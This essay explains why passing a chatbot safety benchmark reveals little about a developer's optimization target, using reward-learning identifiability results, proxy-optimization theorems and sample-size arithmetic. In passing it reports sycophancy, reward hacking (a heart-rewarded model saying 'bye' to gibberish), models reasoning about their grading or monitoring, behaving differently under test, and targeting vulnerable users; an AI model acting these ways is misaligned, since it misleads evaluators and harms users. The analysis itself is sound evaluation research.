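# Why passing the same behavioral evaluation says little about a developer's optimization target

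## What does a behavioral evaluation measure, and what is an optimization target?

A behavioral evaluation is a test that scores an AI system's outputs on chosen inputs, without examining how anyone made the system. Testers send prompts, collect the answers and count how many break a written standard. Developers run these tests before they release a chat model, and buyers and regulators can use the results to compare products. An optimization target is whatever a developer's training, choice of releases and business goals together push upward. One company might try to increase the number of problems its users solve, and another the number of days they open the app. Both can release systems that pass the same evaluation, so a pass may not reveal much about how either system will affect its users.

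### From prompts to a pass mark

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, is a convenient example because MLCommons, the nonprofit association that runs it and builds benchmarks for the AI industry, has published most of the steps. The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language. Half of them are public, for practice, and the official test uses the private half. The prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy, and specialized advice on health or law.

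A program sends each prompt to the system and stores the response. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, a group of language models then labels every response as violating or not violating the standard, and people check a small share of the labels. MLCommons keeps the exact mix of models secret, so that nobody can use it to engineer a perfect score. The score is a plain percentage:

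S = (violating responses ÷ all responses) × 100%

To earn "Excellent", a system must violate the standard on at most 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000. No current system met this threshold when the benchmark came out. The other grades compare a system's violation rate with a reference rate, which is the worse of the rates for the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. "Very Good" means at most half the reference rate, "Good" means up to about one and a half times the reference rate, and "Poor" means at least three times the reference rate. If the reference rate is 2%, for example, a system needs 1% or less for "Very Good". Any of these thresholds can serve as a pass mark, the score or failure rate at which a system counts as having met an evaluation. Ghosh and colleagues intended the overall grade for yes-or-no decisions by nontechnical people, such as whether to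 release a system or buy it.

The score depends only on the responses and their labels. Most of its error comes from the labeling models, which MLCommons tuned to miss few violations and which therefore flag many harmless answers. The score is also limited in scope because each test item is one prompt and one response. Ghosh and colleagues list "cumulative effects of repeated interactions" among the things the benchmark leaves out.

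Different models often earn the same grade. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use. Scores on developers' own tests can be even closer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. In the company's consumer app, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53% of them and its predecessor, Fable 5, to 99.54%, a difference well within the margins of error. If passing required a failure rate of no more than 1%, both would pass, as would Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.80%, while Claude Opus 5 would fail at 1.46%. But when Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the app's standing instructions, it failed on 5.33% of the requests. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular configuration,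 and saying only that the model passed can be misleading.

### How developers train and choose a chat model

The first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model, a network trained on a vast amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, describes how developers then turn the base model into an assistant. They first fine-tune it on example answers, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

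A reward signal might score correctness, helpfulness, safety, or how much users like an answer. People cannot score every response in a large training run, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people or graders would prefer. With several signals in play, each gets a weight, and in the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

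The weights matter as much as the signals do, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, give real ones. Working at Meta, they used three reward models. One predicted helpfulness as expert annotators judge it, one detected unsafe answers, and one estimated the probability that a user would attach a heart emoji to the response. They trained three candidates from the same starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, and only the weight on hearts changed: zero, 0.1 or 0.3. (Each reward model worked on its own set of prompts, so this was a mixture of tasks and not literally one sum per answer.)

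The developer then has to choose a candidate. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, the company put each candidate through tests on fixed datasets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety evaluations that could block the launch. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of everyone else. Han and colleagues ran such a test on all three of their candidates, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the candidate that put no weight on hearts, the middle one collected 9.7% more hearts and the most heart-weighted one 28% more, but their helpfulness scores were 4% and 16% lower, respectively. The best candidate therefore depended on how much each measure mattered, which no training algorithm could decide for the researchers. They thought the middle one struck a healthy balance.

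Choosing among candidates is itself a form of optimization. Suppose the share of users who return the next day varies randomly among candidates, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Always releasing the best of three gains a company about 0.85 points on average over releasing one at random, and releasing the best of ten gains about 1.5. The return rate rises even if no training run used that rate. The gains can accumulate over several updates if each starts from the last winner.

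### Business goal, launch metric, training objective, learned goal

What a chatbot "optimizes for" can mean four different things, and it is easy to mistake a true answer about one for an answer about another.

The business goal is what the company wants from the product, which may be revenue, growth, a mission, or some mixture. OpenAI sells subscriptions, and its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of advertising for users of the free and cheapest tiers. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and credits a "flywheel" in which computing power, research, products and monetization feed one another. It is hard to judge a single chat answer by a goal of this kind, so the company has to translate the goal into something it can count.

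A launch metric is one such count, used to decide which candidate version to release. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down clicks and time spent, but says the company does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they find the product useful. The advertising announcement is firmer: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Both statements can be true, since return visits and time spent are different measures. Paying attention to return visits is also weaker than deciding launches by them, and OpenAI does not specify in either place how much they count when it chooses between two candidates.

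The training objective is the quantity that the training algorithm raises or lowers. In Meta's experiment, it was the weighted mixture of predicted helpfulness, safety and hearts. Retention, meaning whether users stay with the product, was not in that mixture, but Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users whose first-day feedback included more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active that week. They also proposed using the heart predictor, alongside other checks, to block releases that would lower the number of hearts. A commercial concern can therefore shape the training objective through the choice of signal without appearing in the formula, and one measure can serve as both a reward signal and a launch metric.

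The learned goal is what the trained model tends to pursue, and it may differ from the training objective, as Meta's candidate with the most weight on hearts suggests. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the candidate with no weight on hearts to 2.8% in this one, and in one conversation it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Meta wanted satisfied users, and the reward model scored the likelihood of a heart. It is harder to say what the chatbot had learned, because a tendency to please people, a tendency to chase the heart predictor's score and a habit of closing warmly would all produce many of the same sentences. Developers now track whether models attend to their own grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6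 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored as well as about the task.

The developer's optimization target consists of the business goal, the launch metric and the training objective. It does not include the model's learned goal. That goal results from the process, and the developer may not want it or know about it. Reward weights, launch decisions and revenue plans are in the company's records, but researchers would have to study the model to find a learned goal, if there is one. An honest and complete account of the target could therefore leave the learned goal unknown.

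### Assistants A and B

Two hypothetical chat assistants, A and B, illustrate the problem. They come from different developers, who start with the same base model and make their money from subscriptions. Each assistant must fail on fewer than 1% of the prompts in the same safety suite. A's developer asks users four weeks after a conversation whether the help turned out to be useful, and trains A on their answers. B's developer trains B on whether the user comes back the next day. For simplicity, each developer also chooses which versions to release by the measure it trains on.

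Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for help getting a deposit back, and the assistant writes a complete letter to the landlord. The landlord pays. The tenant never opens the assistant again but reports four weeks later that the help was useful. A's training gives this answer full reward, while B's gives it none. The assistant could instead explain half of the procedure and offer to go through the rest the next day. B's training rewards that answer if the tenant returns. Neither answer would count as a violation in a safety suite.

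The two measures often agree. A student preparing for an exam may come back every day because the explanations are good, and B's developer may sincerely regard return visits as a sign of usefulness, much as OpenAI does. A's measure also has flaws. Many users will ignore a survey, some will misremember, and a signal that arrives a month late is awkward to train on. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are harder to model. They also list a next-day return among the signals a developer could use, so B is a plausible example.

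The situation that A's and B's developers share can be written as a constrained maximization:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ c

Here π stands for a system that the developer could build from the base model, J for the quantity the developer pushes upward, C for the failure rate on the safety suite and c for the pass mark. For A, J is the average usefulness report after four weeks. For B, it is the share of users who return the next day. C and c are the same for both, with c at 1%. (The pass mark here is "under 1%", and the difference between "under" and "at most" does no work in what follows.)

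Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which presents a method OpenAI used for GPT-5, describes the aim in similar terms, as helping users as fully as possible "within safety constraints". But the method subtracts reward for unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity, so safety is a penalty rather than a strict limit. The same is true of Meta's weighted mixture. Han and colleagues suggest a true constraint only as future work, and it would require the model to stay helpful while maximizing hearts. Developers usually apply the strict limit at the end, when they choose which model to release. A developer who trains several candidates with different weights, discards those that fail the safety evaluation and releases the one with the best launch metric is carrying out a rough version of the maximization, whatever training algorithm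 they used.

Suppose that A and B are each tested on the same number of prompts, 12,000, and each fail on 96. Both have a failure rate of 0.8%, with a sampling margin of about 0.16 percentage points either way, so both are below the threshold c. If the labels are right, the pass confirms that C ≤ c for prompts like those in the suite. It doesn't identify J, because the failure rate is calculated from the prompts, the responses and the written standard, without using any information about whether the developer was trying to increase usefulness reports or return visits.

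How far a system scores below the limit is weak evidence of what its developer optimized for. Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety tended to conflict. When J and C conflict in this way, a determined developer will end up just below the limit, but otherwise the system may settle far below it. Either can happen with A's measure or with B's. More prompts would shrink the margin around C, but whether any amount of output data could single out J is a question of identifiability, on which there are proofs.

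## Can different objectives produce the same test results?

They can, and sometimes no amount of testing would tell the objectives apart. Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a quantity that isn't identifiable. Suppose a language model grades chatbot answers and favors long ones, and nobody has unbiased human ratings to compare with its grades. Grading a million more answers gives a more precise estimate of how the grader scores answers, but it doesn't show how useful people find them.

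Collecting more data reduces sampling error but doesn't solve an identifiability problem. Suppose testers can run every prompt in a suite an unlimited number of times, so that they know the exact probability of each response. They still know how the model behaves only on those prompts.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior that earns it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding the reward from the behavior. They used a standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a probability for each next state s′, a reward R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the state could be the conversation so far and the user's circumstances, the action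 could be a reply, and the next state could be whatever the user does afterward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward on average.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy was optimal and still found that a large set of rewards would fit it. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. They proposed choosing rewards that make the observed policy outperform the alternatives by a wide margin. This method selects a reward, but the researcher supplies the preference for wide margins, and the observed behavior is no evidence for it.

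An outsider looking at a chatbot has much the same problem. The developer's training and release decisions select a policy π. The outsider sees some of its responses and wants to know J, the quantity those decisions increase. The comparison is imperfect, since J may include a launch metric that no training run used. But if several rewards would have led to the same π, the outsider can't tell from the responses which one the developer used.

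*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out how much each kind of data leaves undetermined about the true reward. It represents each kind of data as a function f, where f(R) is everything an observer with unlimited data would see if the true reward were R. The observer can't distinguish R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂).

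| What the observer sees | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy, in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| A noisy policy that favors better actions by a known formula | Potential shaping (explained below), and how an action's reward is spread over its possible outcomes, if the average stays the same |
| An optimal policy, only in the states it visits | Any change that keeps the same actions best in those states, with the reward elsewhere almost free |
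| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences of behavior | A restricted form of potential shaping, and rewards for events that can never be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of behavior, including single steps | Only rewards for events that cannot happen |

A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. A perfect judge's choices show only which of two behaviors is better. If a judge errs more often when the behaviors are closer in value, and the observer knows exactly how the error rate depends on that difference, the error rate also shows how much better one behavior is. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the form of the noise in the judgments and on having infinite data.

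A safety suite provides less information than most rows of the table assume, because it records responses only in the states that testers chose. Scoring those responses discards more information. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. So if the responses can't distinguish two rewards, the failure rate can't either, and a pass or fail result contains even less information than the failure rate.

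Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) demonstrated the problem numerically in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They chose a reward, computed its optimal policy, and then tried to recover the reward from exact knowledge of the policy and of how the environment worked. The reward they recovered was wrong, even though its optimal policy was close to the original. They used no samples, so sampling error could not explain the failure.

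### Harmless ambiguity

An outsider often doesn't need the exact reward. As Skalse and colleagues point out, ambiguity causes no trouble if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended application. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes the numbers and leaves the best policy alone. Potential shaping is a less obvious case:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

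The potential, Φ, assigns a number to each state. The agent gains that number in reward when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves.

Suppose the developer gives the tenant's half-written letter to the landlord a potential of 5, and the start and the finished letter a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. Writing the first half adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 to the reward. Finishing at the next step adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which discounting turns into −4.5, so the two additions cancel. If the assistant instead stalls halfway forever, it loses 0.5 at every further step, and the discounted losses total 4.5, which also cancels the first gain. An assistant that writes the whole letter in one reply gets nothing extra. Every route therefore has the same total discounted reward as before.

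Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this holds for any potential. Klassen (2016), in slides with the same title, sets out the proof briefly. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After shaping, that value becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the action, so the actions keep their order and shaping cannot change which policy is best. The same amount is subtracted when the agent goes on to follow some other policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. People use shaping because it can change how fast an algorithm learns, so two training runs stopped early might still differ.

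A bonus that isn't based on a potential can change which behavior earns the most reward. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal, with no discounting, and a designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. Going forward and back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle earns more by circling forever than by reaching the goal. A potential-based bonus would also subtract 3 points for each move back, so the round trip would lose 2 points, as it did without the bonus. Klassen quotes researchers who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal without punishing it for driving away, and it circled its starting point.

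Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential shaping and rescaling by a positive number can alter the best policy in some environment. Other changes are guaranteed to preserve the best policy only under further assumptions about the environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the corresponding limit on inference to a 2002 result in economics, where researchers infer people's preferences from their choices over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit from small tables of states to much more general spaces. In its setting, a type of noisy policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in cases that never arise under the policy.

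So two developers could write down different formulas and still aim for the same behavior. Comparing only the formulas would then reveal a difference that doesn't affect users.

### Harmful ambiguity: the lonely user

Assistants A and B, the hypothetical pair whose developers maximize usefulness reports after four weeks and next-day returns, differ in a way that does affect users. Suppose someone asks each of them for instructions for making a poison. Giving the instructions would violate the safety suite's standard, and both developers have to keep violations under 1%, so both assistants refuse. Then a user writes late one evening to say that they are lonely. Each assistant can give either of two replies, which score as follows on invented but plausible numbers:

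| Reply | Benefit (average usefulness report, 0 to 1) | Return (chance of coming back the next day) |
|---|---|---|
| "Call a friend" | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "Keep talking to me" | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A's developer rewards benefit, which is 1.0 for suggesting that the user call a friend and 0.3 for inviting the user to keep talking, so A suggests the call. B's developer rewards returns, which are 0.4 for suggesting the call and 0.7 for the invitation, so B invites the user to keep talking. The standard permits both replies. No potential function could turn one column into the other, because shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of both replies and so can't reverse their order.

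The suite could miss this difference in two ways. If it contains no lonely users, A and B could give the same answer to every prompt. If it contains thousands of them but counts no violations by either assistant, the transcripts would differ while the failure rates would be the same. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not fix either problem.

Reading the transcripts would show that the assistants differ, but not exactly what each developer wants. Suppose a third developer gives benefit a weight of w and returns a weight of 1 − w. "Call a friend" then scores 0.4 + 0.6w and "Keep talking to me" scores 0.7 − 0.4w. The first score is higher whenever w is above 0.3, so a developer who puts 31% of the weight on benefit and one who puts all of it there would give the lonely user the same answer. Their answers would differ for some other user, for whom the same gain in benefit meant a larger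 loss in returns.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general result. Two hypotheses about a system are behaviorally equivalent under an evaluation if both would produce every possible set of results with the same probability. The theorem assumes that the evaluation covers a finite set of interactions, that the systems may respond to cues that a test is under way, and that at least two hypotheses match on the tested interactions and diverge on others. Under these assumptions, no test built on that evaluation can single out one of the matching hypotheses. The proof is short because this conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether real systems come in such pairs. Santos-Grueiro focuses mainly on systems that react to being tested, but the lonely user example shows that the problem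 can arise without such reactions. A and B could treat every test exactly like ordinary use and still differ in situations the suite didn't cover.

B's developer might answer that return visits are a good enough stand-in for benefit because people come back to things that help them. That would be reassuring if raising the return rate could never lower the benefit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a stand-in "unhackable" and show that this condition is extremely hard to meet. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem precisely. If the developer can freely adjust a policy's probabilities, even within a small range, then a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies in that range identically or one gives all of them the same value.

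If an assistant invites a share q of lonely users to keep talking, their return rate is 0.4 + 0.3q and their average benefit is 1.0 − 0.7q. Raising q by 0.1 therefore adds 0.03 to the return rate and subtracts 0.07 from the benefit. Whenever a small change raises one reward and lowers another, a developer who optimizes either one will lose some of the other.

The theorem doesn't cover a choice from a finite set of policies. For any such set, under a mild condition, some stand-in differs from the true reward but is still safe to maximize within the set. A developer with three finished candidates may therefore find that they rank in the same order by return rate as by benefit. But the result guarantees only that a safe stand-in exists for those candidates. Somebody has to measure the benefit to learn whether the return rate is one.

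### Goals and mistakes look alike

All this assumes that the developer's process reliably achieves its aim. If the process makes mistakes, a developer with A's objective could release an assistant that behaves like B's. For example, a reward model might score warmth as if it were help, and a developer who wanted to benefit users would then release an assistant that asks lonely users to keep talking.

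In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows an agent's policy π and its environment perfectly, which is far more than any tester knows. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward R and a planner p, so that p(R) = π. A planner is any procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward into a policy. Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner, because a planner could ignore its reward and output π regardless.

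The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations, and an agent that ignores its own goals seems a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that it doesn't help. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then applies p. Hence

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An agent that competently pursues a reward R behaves identically to one that has the reward −R but always chooses the worst action for it. The second description is barely longer, since it adds only two minus signs. The same behavior can also be described as a reward of zero with a planner that ignores reward, which is close to the shortest description that fits. The true explanation of a person's behavior is probably much longer because it has to include that person's biases.

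The result holds only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines, because program length depends on the language, and somebody could design a peculiar one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that true explanations are long, and support this with qualitative arguments. They also acknowledge that people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone.

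Testing in more situations can remove some kinds of ambiguity, but not this one. Skalse and Abate (2024), writing about human preferences in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't expect anyone to eliminate ambiguity from such inferences, or errors in the assumed link between goals and behavior, "except possibly in very narrow domains". A company is easier to study in one respect, because its training code, reward weights and launch decisions leave records. Someone who could read them would have to guess much less about the planner. Methods that estimate a reward only from a language model's behavior lack this advantage.

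### Does the objective matter if the behavior is identical?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still say that the developer's objective doesn't matter, because chatbots affect people through their output. If A and B gave the same replies with the same probabilities to every possible input, their users would have the same conversations, and nobody would be better or worse off because one developer had aimed for usefulness and the other for return visits.

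The skeptic is right about two fixed systems that behave identically on every input. Theory supports an even stronger version of the point. Skalse and colleagues found that, as long as the environment stays the same, most of the data sources they studied leave only ambiguity that doesn't interfere with computing a best policy. A regulator who could observe a system's response to every input, and who knew that the system would never change, could ignore the objective and judge the responses. Neither condition holds for a chatbot that millions of people use and that its developer keeps updating.

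Testers see very few of the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word prompts, and a conversation contains many prompts. An official AILuminate test uses 12,000 single prompts. Most of the 10⁶⁰ are gibberish, and similar prompts tend to get similar answers, so testers can learn a lot from a good sample. A random sample of ordinary conversations would include some with lonely users. Santos-Grueiro also proves that a system can behave differently in tests than in use only to the extent that it can observe something that distinguishes the two. Realistic tests are therefore an improvement, provided that someone records the differences they reveal. A suite that counts violations would still pass both replies to the lonely user.

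Rewards that agree may also disagree once the conditions of use change. Suppose half of the users who get a certain reply return the next day. One developer always gives the reply 1 point, and another gives it 2 points if the user returns and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1 point from each. An alternative reply earns 1.5 points from either developer, so both train their assistants to give the alternative. Then the app begins to send notifications, and 90% of users who get the first reply return. That reply now averages 1 point from the first developer and 1.8 from the second, so at the next round of training only the second developer's assistant switches to it. No one could have predicted this difference from the assistants' earlier behavior, because the two rewards had the same average for every reply.

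Skalse and colleagues prove a strong form of this result. Many kinds of data, including complete knowledge of an optimal policy, leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in the new environment than in the old one. The proof requires rewards that depend on what happens after an action, such as a reward for return visits, and the conclusion is weaker for simpler rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found that observing behavior in several environments helps, but it may not be enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for rewards inferred from two environments to carry over to a third. When the condition fails, some rewards that fit the behavior in both environments lead to a worse policy in the third.

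The most practical problem with the skeptic's argument is that it leaves out later versions. Even if A and B were identical today, one developer would choose the next version by reports of usefulness and the other by return visits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when someone keeps maximizing a measure that omits part of what people value. In its model, people are better off with more of any of the world's several attributes, but limited resources eventually force trade-offs among them. The optimizer is given a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

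They illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. In a simple calculation, those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, no attribute can fall below zero, and resources shift evenly from the second pair to the first. The total value rises from 16 to 20 when all four attributes reach 5, then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1. Somebody who evaluated the recommender when all four attributes were at 5 would see a product that had been improving steadily, even though optimizing the proxy further would lower its total value.

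The theorem itself is harsher. It concludes that the total value will eventually drop below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm does the optimizing. This requires several assumptions:

- The proxy stays fixed and leaves out at least one attribute.
- Optimization continues until the proxy approaches the highest value it can reach.
- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level. (Formally, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact.)
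- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the calculation above, the floor at zero is what stops the loss at 14.1.

These are strong assumptions, and companies change their metrics. The theorem also gives no timetable, so a product could spend years on the rising part of the curve. A's developer has no special reason for reassurance, because its survey omits any effect that users don't notice or report. But the theorem explains why a developer's sincere observation that return visits and usefulness have risen together so far is weak evidence about the next ten updates.

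Return visits are also supposed to be a means to something else, which raises another difficulty. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an example in which an agent can reach a valuable goal through an intermediate state that has no value in itself. After reaching the goal, worth M points, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward is correct except that it gives M/20 points for each step in the intermediate state, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there, and never goes on to the goal. The example is designed to make a small error have a large effect, and it doesn't show how often this happens in real products. But it shows that a developer can value the goal twenty times more than the means to it and still get a system that pursues only the means.

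Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the decline. One is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A pass mark does something like this for a single attribute, the rate of violations, but lets loneliness, dependence and everything else change. The other is to revise the proxy repeatedly, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. Each round leaves people better off if the optimizer makes only small changes between revisions and doesn't waste resources. To revise the proxy this way, the developer has to know how the omitted attributes are changing, which a count of violations doesn't measure.

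## How large a difference can a test miss?

Real evaluation suites contain at most several thousand prompts, so they can miss differences that unlimited data would reveal. For a product with a billion users, a missed difference can amount to millions of replies a day.

### No failures in 1,000 prompts

Suppose a system fails on a share p of prompts, and testers draw n prompts independently. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

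p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. If it were any higher, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

PPC Land's *ChatGPT sends 190x less traffic than Google* puts ChatGPT's use in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.5 billion a day. At that volume, 0.3% is 7.5 million replies a day. Even a test with no failures in 12,000 prompts, the number an official AILuminate test uses, would be consistent with as many as 625,000 failures a day. Today's volume is probably higher, because ChatGPT has more users. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reported more than 500 million weekly users alongside the same daily figure, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report quoting an OpenAI executive, gives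 1.2 billion in November 2026.

This multiplication is valid only if the test prompts resemble ordinary messages, but safety suites concentrate on hazardous subjects. If one real message in a thousand resembled the suite's prompts, the limit would be 7,500 replies a day.

The rule also requires independent prompts, but test writers often write several versions of the same scenario. If a suite has 100 scenarios in ten wordings each, and a system always passes or fails all ten wordings together, the 1,000 prompts contain only 100 independent observations. The limit is then about 3%. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured how safely models control robots. Its 11,480 episodes came from only eleven tasks, which each model repeated ten times under every set of conditions, so Alt based the margins of error on the eleven tasks. Unsafe actions were 33 percentage points more common in simulated robot control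 than in chat, with a 95% interval from 22 to 43.

### Telling 2% from 3%

Comparing two systems takes more prompts than setting a limit for one. The usual formula for the number of prompts per system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a difference that exists, at 80%. For rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives about 3,800 prompts per system. With 1,000 each, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 30%, so two systems may score "within the margin of error" because the suite is too small to detect the difference between them.

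The second system fails 50% more often than the first. If the behavior concerns ordinary messages, a difference of one percentage point amounts to 25 million replies a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. Both systems would pass a test that allowed a failure rate of up to 5%, however many prompts the testers used.

A stricter pass mark makes such comparisons harder. Suppose that assistants A and B must fail on fewer than 1% of prompts, and their true failure rates are 0.6% and 0.9%. As before, B fails 1.5 times as often as A, but detecting the difference now takes about 13,000 prompts per assistant. B would pass a 12,000-prompt test nearly 90% of the time. If the two systems tend to fail on the same prompts, testers can use somewhat fewer prompts by giving both systems the same ones and comparing the results pair by pair.

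### Small effects over many conversations

A test counts failures per prompt, but a user may read thousands of replies. If each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a user gets at least one failure in T replies is

1 − (1 − p)^T

For p = 0.3% and T = 1,000, a user has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, yet a clean run of 1,000 prompts can barely rule out this failure rate. At ten replies a day, a user reaches 1,000 replies in just over three months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, so T may grow faster than a new user's habits suggest.

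The formula assumes that p is the same for everyone. If the average failure rate is 0.1% and all users face that rate, 63% of them will see a failure within 1,000 replies. But the same average could come from 2% of users who face a rate of 5% while everyone else faces zero. Then at most 2% of users ever see a failure, and each of them sees about 50 in 1,000 replies. A suite that reports only the average can't distinguish these cases.

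Replies within a conversation are also not independent. A model conditions each reply on the earlier ones, so one bad answer can make the next more likely. Each reply then has its own probability of being bad, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T). A suite of single prompts measures only p₁, the probability for the first reply.

Neither version covers harm in which no single reply fails. B's invitations to keep talking violate nothing, so p is zero and stays zero. What matters is whether their effects add up. Suppose that one conversation a day lowers a lonely user's chance of contacting a friend by 0.1 percentage points, and that a share λ of the accumulated effect carries over to the next day:

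effect tomorrow = λ × effect today + 0.1

If a share λ of the effect carries over each day, the total approaches 0.1 ÷ (1 − λ). If 90% carries over, the total never exceeds one percentage point, which hardly matters. If 99% carries over, it reaches 8.4 points after 180 days and keeps rising toward 10. If nothing fades, it reaches 18 points after 180 days. These numbers are invented, but they show that the harm depends heavily on λ. Because λ is a property of the user, testers can't estimate it from the assistant's replies. Estimating it requires following real users for weeks or months.

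### Rare users and missing cues

Averages can also hide a behavior that appears only with certain people. In one experiment on training for approval, models learned to target 2% of users. If the same share of users triggers the behavior being tested, testers who draw 149 users at random have a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹) of including at least one who triggers it.

A test can include such a user and still miss the problem. If the sample of 149 contains exactly one, and the assistant fails only with that user, the failure rate is 0.67% and the system passes at a 1% pass mark. Comparing two systems within the group is even harder, because testers need 3,800 of these users per system to tell a 2% failure rate from a 3% one. With random sampling, that means about 190,000 users. Testers need far fewer people if they recruit directly from the group, but they have to know which group it is.

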